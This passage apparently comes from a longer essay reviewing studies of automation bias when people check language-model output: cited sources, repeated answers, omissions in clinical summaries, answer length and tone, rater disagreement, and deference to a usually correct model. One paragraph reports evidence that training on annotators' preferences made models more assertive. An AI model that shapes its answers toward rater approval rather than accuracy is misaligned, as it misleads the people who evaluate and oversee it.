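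Links seem to have reassured people, who were more confident in their answers when Theta gave sources, even if Theta was wrong (5.43 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale). Reading the sources also seems to have exposed errors, as 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when a source contradicted it. But participants opened a link in only 318 of the 1,232 cases that had them, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. Those who did answered 60.1% of the questions correctly, against 49.2% for those who didn't, though people who choose to open links may be more careful in general. Always agreeing with Theta would have scored 50%. So even readers who opened real and relevant sources were wrong 40% of the time, whereas Skitka's unaided students, with only the gauges and the map, caught almost everything.

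A reader who has no source to check can still compare several answers from the same model. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people at a university ten GPT-4 answers to the same question instead of one. Questionnaires on trust and workload showed no significant differences, but some participants used the ten answers as a cross-check and took agreement among them as a sign of accuracy. This cross-check fails when the model repeats a mistake. In one puzzle, Keira is the oldest in her family and has brothers, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has brothers, and Olive has a sister. The question is which of them has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers reproduced in the paper begin by naming Keira.

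### Missing from which list?

Skitka could count omission errors because she had written the list of events herself. Researchers can likewise tell whether a rater overlooked missing content only if someone knows what the text should have contained.

People often judge open-ended text without settling their criteria beforehand. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that developers evaluating model output kept revising their criteria as they read, because reading the outputs helped them work out what they wanted. The paper calls this "criteria drift". *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also observed it, and raises the question of how much people are refining their criteria and how much they are reacting to the particular outputs in front of them. If they are mostly reacting, they will undercount omissions. A fact that appears in some outputs can make a rater notice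 its absence from others, but a fact that the model always leaves out may never become a criterion.

The list used to count omissions can change the result more than any moderator does. Suppose a consultation transcript contains 20 clinical facts. The model's summary includes eight and omits twelve, and the doctor who will use the summary thinks three of the twelve matter. A rater notices two of those three and no other omissions. She missed 33% of the omissions that matter to the doctor (one of three), but 83% of all omissions from the transcript (ten of twelve).

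For text, then, an omission error has to mean failing to notice that the text lacks an item on a list set before rating began. Even with this definition, plain rating only loosely matches the cockpit case, because there is no separate aid that failed to flag the problem, and the rater may not have thought of the missing fact.

A source document can supply the list. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* describes a test in which actors performed eight consultations and seven AI scribes wrote notes on them. The researchers compared each note with a human-validated transcript, so they could count every clinical detail that a scribe left out. They did not use doctors' own notes as the standard because those vary too much. However, a transcript and a summary have different purposes, as the researchers acknowledge, so some of the omissions they counted may be details that a good note should leave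 out.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes a way to detect omissions without searching the summary for missing facts. It replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and uses a language model to calculate how probable the same summary is given each version. For example, if the source records a penicillin allergy and the summary mentions it, changing the source to an aspirin allergy should make the summary much less probable. If the summary doesn't mention allergies, the change should make little difference. Someone, or another model, still has to choose which facts to test.

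### Long answers and confident ones

A cockpit panel gives much the same short message whether it is right or wrong, while a language model's answer can run from a few words to several pages. Length may act as a cue if readers take detail as a sign of knowledge, and it can add to their workload because there is more to read and check.

There is fairly good evidence that length is a cue. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. In one set of experiments, 179 people saw answers with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement of how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one was 0.54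 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is guessing.

The models' internal confidence was more informative than their explanations. In an earlier set of experiments with ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.6 on the same measure, while the probabilities the models assigned internally to their answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the judgements in which low-confidence answers came with "I am not sure" and high-confidence answers with "I am sure". People's estimates were more accurate in this simulation. Text can therefore convey a model's confidence somewhat as a gauge would, provided that developers train the model to express its doubts.

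Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, used planted errors to test how the length of an answer affects people's judgments of it. They had 24 people, most of them in analytical jobs, judge 15 ChatGPT answers to questions from a standard test of critical thinking. Eight answers were right. In the other seven, the researchers left the reasoning intact and put an error in the final conclusion. They sorted the answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length.

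| Estimated chance of judging the answer correctly | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer was right | 72% | 81% | 80% |
| Answer was wrong (95% interval) | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |

Friedman and colleagues see a possible "sweet spot" at medium length, but the evidence for it is thin. They sorted the answers by length instead of writing each one at three lengths, so differences between the questions could explain the apparent effect of length. The seven wrong answers were split across three groups, with two or three in each, so one or two easy items could have produced the whole peak. The intervals also overlap. Longer answers took longer to read, as the team notes, so the study can't separate the effect of length as a cue from the effect of the extra reading.

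More strikingly, people caught fewer of the short and long wrong answers than they would have by guessing, even though the reasoning on the page pointed to the opposite conclusion. Some participants noticed the contradiction, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Contradictions helped Kim's participants more, perhaps because comparing two population figures is easier than following an argument about assumptions.

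Tone matters as well as length. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertively models phrased their outputs and found that this distorted annotators' judgements of errors. Developers also train models partly on raters' approval, so the text may already be shaped towards what raters accept. The paper offers preliminary evidence of this. Annotators preferred assertive outputs, and training on their preferences seemed to make models more assertive.

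None of these experiments varied fluency, meaning how smoothly a text reads. The common claim that fluent prose hides errors is plausible, but testing it would require putting the same false statement into smooth and clumsy versions of the same paragraph. Experimenters can vary length, tone and fluency while holding the facts constant, much as a cockpit researcher can change the design of a display. These features make model text a more complicated aid than a warning panel, but they don't prevent the comparison.

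### When careful raters disagree

Disagreement between raters can be greater than it looks. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged 60 test cases from an AI application. They agreed on 83.3% of them, which sounds high. But Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.359, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The formula is

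kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

and solving it for chance agreement gives about 74%. The two evaluators presumably gave most cases the same verdict, so they would have agreed on three-quarters of them even by assigning their verdicts at random in the same proportions.

The two evaluators disagreed on ten cases. They made at least ten errors between them if every case had a right answer, but they may have made none if the ten were matters of judgement. A researcher who took one evaluator's verdicts as the truth would count ten errors against the other, though possibly none came from relying on a machine.

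Experts can also differ about which text is best. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) compared summaries by specialists with summaries by three models in 50 blind reviews. Reviewers ranked the specialist's summary first in 52% of the reviews. In nearly half they preferred a model's, and those choices can't be counted as mistakes.

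Even what counts as false content depends on the rules for checking. Many evaluations treat anything that isn't in the source document as a hallucination. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that this penalises human writers, who often add background on purpose, and proposes counting only claims that no credible source supports. Suppose a summary of a company report adds the correct year the company was founded, which the report doesn't mention. A rater who accepts the year makes a commission error under the first rule but no error under the second.

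This problem isn't unique to text, though. The pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells and the radiologists who assigned categories to mammograms were also making graded judgements. Researchers can still measure how far an aid moves people's judgements, as Rosbach and colleagues did with the pathologists. That doesn't require a right answer, but it shows only that a suggestion influenced people, not whether it made their judgements worse.

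This kind of measure is also hard to apply when the aid gives a text instead of a number. A person may accept a model's argument for one option and still choose the other, which makes it unclear whether she relied on the model. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of a model's draft remains in the final version. But the amount of editing also depends on people's writing preferences, as the range among the physicians at Davis suggests. Planting faults that every expert recognises as faults gives a clearer measure, but it limits a study to the part of quality that nobody disputes.

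### When the model is the better judge

In the simulator, following the aid when a gauge contradicted it was always a mistake, but a language model is often more reliable than the person checking it. Steyvers and colleagues had some participants answer difficult multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answer. These participants chose the model's answer in 82% of responses. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so on average they would have done better by accepting its answer.

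Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, give a fuller picture because their experiment included people who worked without the model. Eighty crowd workers each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims were written to mislead, and half were false. Some workers saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a short explanation by ChatGPT based on those passages, both, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim. ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

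| What workers saw with the claim | Correct verdicts where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Correct verdicts where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Workers who saw only the explanation got 74% of the claims right, compared with 73% for workers with the passages and 59% for workers with neither. Per hundred claims, the explanation added about 20 correct verdicts and took away about three. Workers also spent about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But a worker who copied all of ChatGPT's verdicts would have scored 78%, so deferring to ChatGPT was sensible if the goal was to be right as often as possible.

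Calling deference a bias therefore requires a standard other than agreement with the model. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging by outcomes. On their definition, a person overrelies if she relies on a model and doesn't achieve what she wanted, and underrelies if she fails without the model when relying on it would have succeeded. This definition can apply to tasks with no answer key, such as planning or advice, but it also depends on luck. Someone who sensibly follows a source that is right 78% of the time will count as overreliant the other 22% of the time.

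A better test, which follows from the definition of automation bias, is whether the worker ignored evidence that could have changed her mind. If she had only the explanation and didn't know the subject, she had little else to weigh, so copying the verdict was reasonable. She would have been biased if she also had the passages and ignored them, even on the claims that ChatGPT got right.

The purpose of the checking matters too. If a rater's job is to find errors, the three verdicts that the explanation spoiled in every hundred claims matter more than the 20 it improved, since the model could have supplied the right answers without her. As models improve, the case for deferring to them gets stronger, but their remaining errors also get harder to catch. Ibrahim and colleagues expect those errors to look increasingly convincing.

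### One summary, checked with and without its source

Most of these differences shrink when the rater has something independent to check against. This can be a test for a model's code, at least for the behaviour the test covers, or the source document for a summary. The following example considers four faults in a model's summary of a patient's record. The first comes from *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study in which clinicians rated summaries of simulated records. The second is an illustration from *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, and the other two are invented.

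| The summary | The record | Rater with the summary only | Rater with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin dose increased because diabetes control was worsening | Dose increased because the patient tolerated the lower one; nobody had repeated the blood test yet | Sees a common reason for a higher dose | Finds the fault by looking up the dose change |
| Symptoms caused by anxiety | The patient said, "I think this is anxiety" | May wonder who made the diagnosis | Finds the fault by reading the patient's words |
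| A two-week cough, later a month-long cough | A two-week cough | Sees the contradiction but can't resolve it | Resolves it |
| Nothing about blood-pressure tablets | The patient has stopped taking them | Has no reason to think of them | Finds the gap only by reading that part of the record |

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports that a clinician in the rating study caught the metformin error by reviewing the full record. Without the record, accepting that sentence would have been a reasonable guess, since it was plausible. A rater who has the record but accepts the sentence without opening the record makes the same kind of commission error as Skitka's students. With the record available, failing to notice the missing tablets is an omission error, because the record establishes what the patient said and did, though doctors may still disagree about which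 facts belong in a summary.

The patient's record also makes an unaided group possible, which plain rating lacks. One group of doctors could answer questions about the patient from the record alone, a second from the record and the model's summary, and a third from the summary alone. The second group's extra errors compared with the first would measure automation bias, provided that the first group also had enough time to read. The third group's errors would show how plausible the summary's faults are.

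Si's experiment came close to this design. The workers who saw only the passages correspond to the students who flew with only the gauges, and those who also saw the explanation correspond to the students who also had the aid. Adding the explanation raised accuracy from 79% to 87% when ChatGPT was right and lowered it from 54% to 43% when ChatGPT was wrong. Skitka's aid also helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. But with only 16 workers in each of Si's groups, either difference could be due to chance.

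Si's passages were also a much less reliable check than Skitka's gauges. Workers who had only the passages did little better than chance on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. For 18.5% of the 200 claims, the passages lacked some of the evidence needed to reach a verdict, and ChatGPT, which had read the same passages, was wrong more often on those claims. Based on the published percentages, they accounted for about 12 of its 44 wrong explanations. Skitka's gauges stayed correct when the aid failed, whereas a model and a person who rely on the same incomplete passages can both be wrong.

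Giving raters the complete source restores the classic structure only if they have time to use it. For *FABLES* (2024), paid annotators checked summaries of 26 books claim by claim, with quotations from the book as evidence. Collecting 3,158 judgements cost $5,200, or about $200 a book. *LongEval* (2023) reports that nearly all its annotators thought they had to read the whole source before judging a long summary. Software can highlight the passages that seem relevant to each summary sentence, but the most accurate method tested in *LongEval* had a recall of only 61% when it offered three passages per sentence. A rater who reads only the highlights is relying on a second aid that will miss many of the passages she needs. *LongEval* therefore recommends that annotators read the entire source and not rely solely on the highlights.
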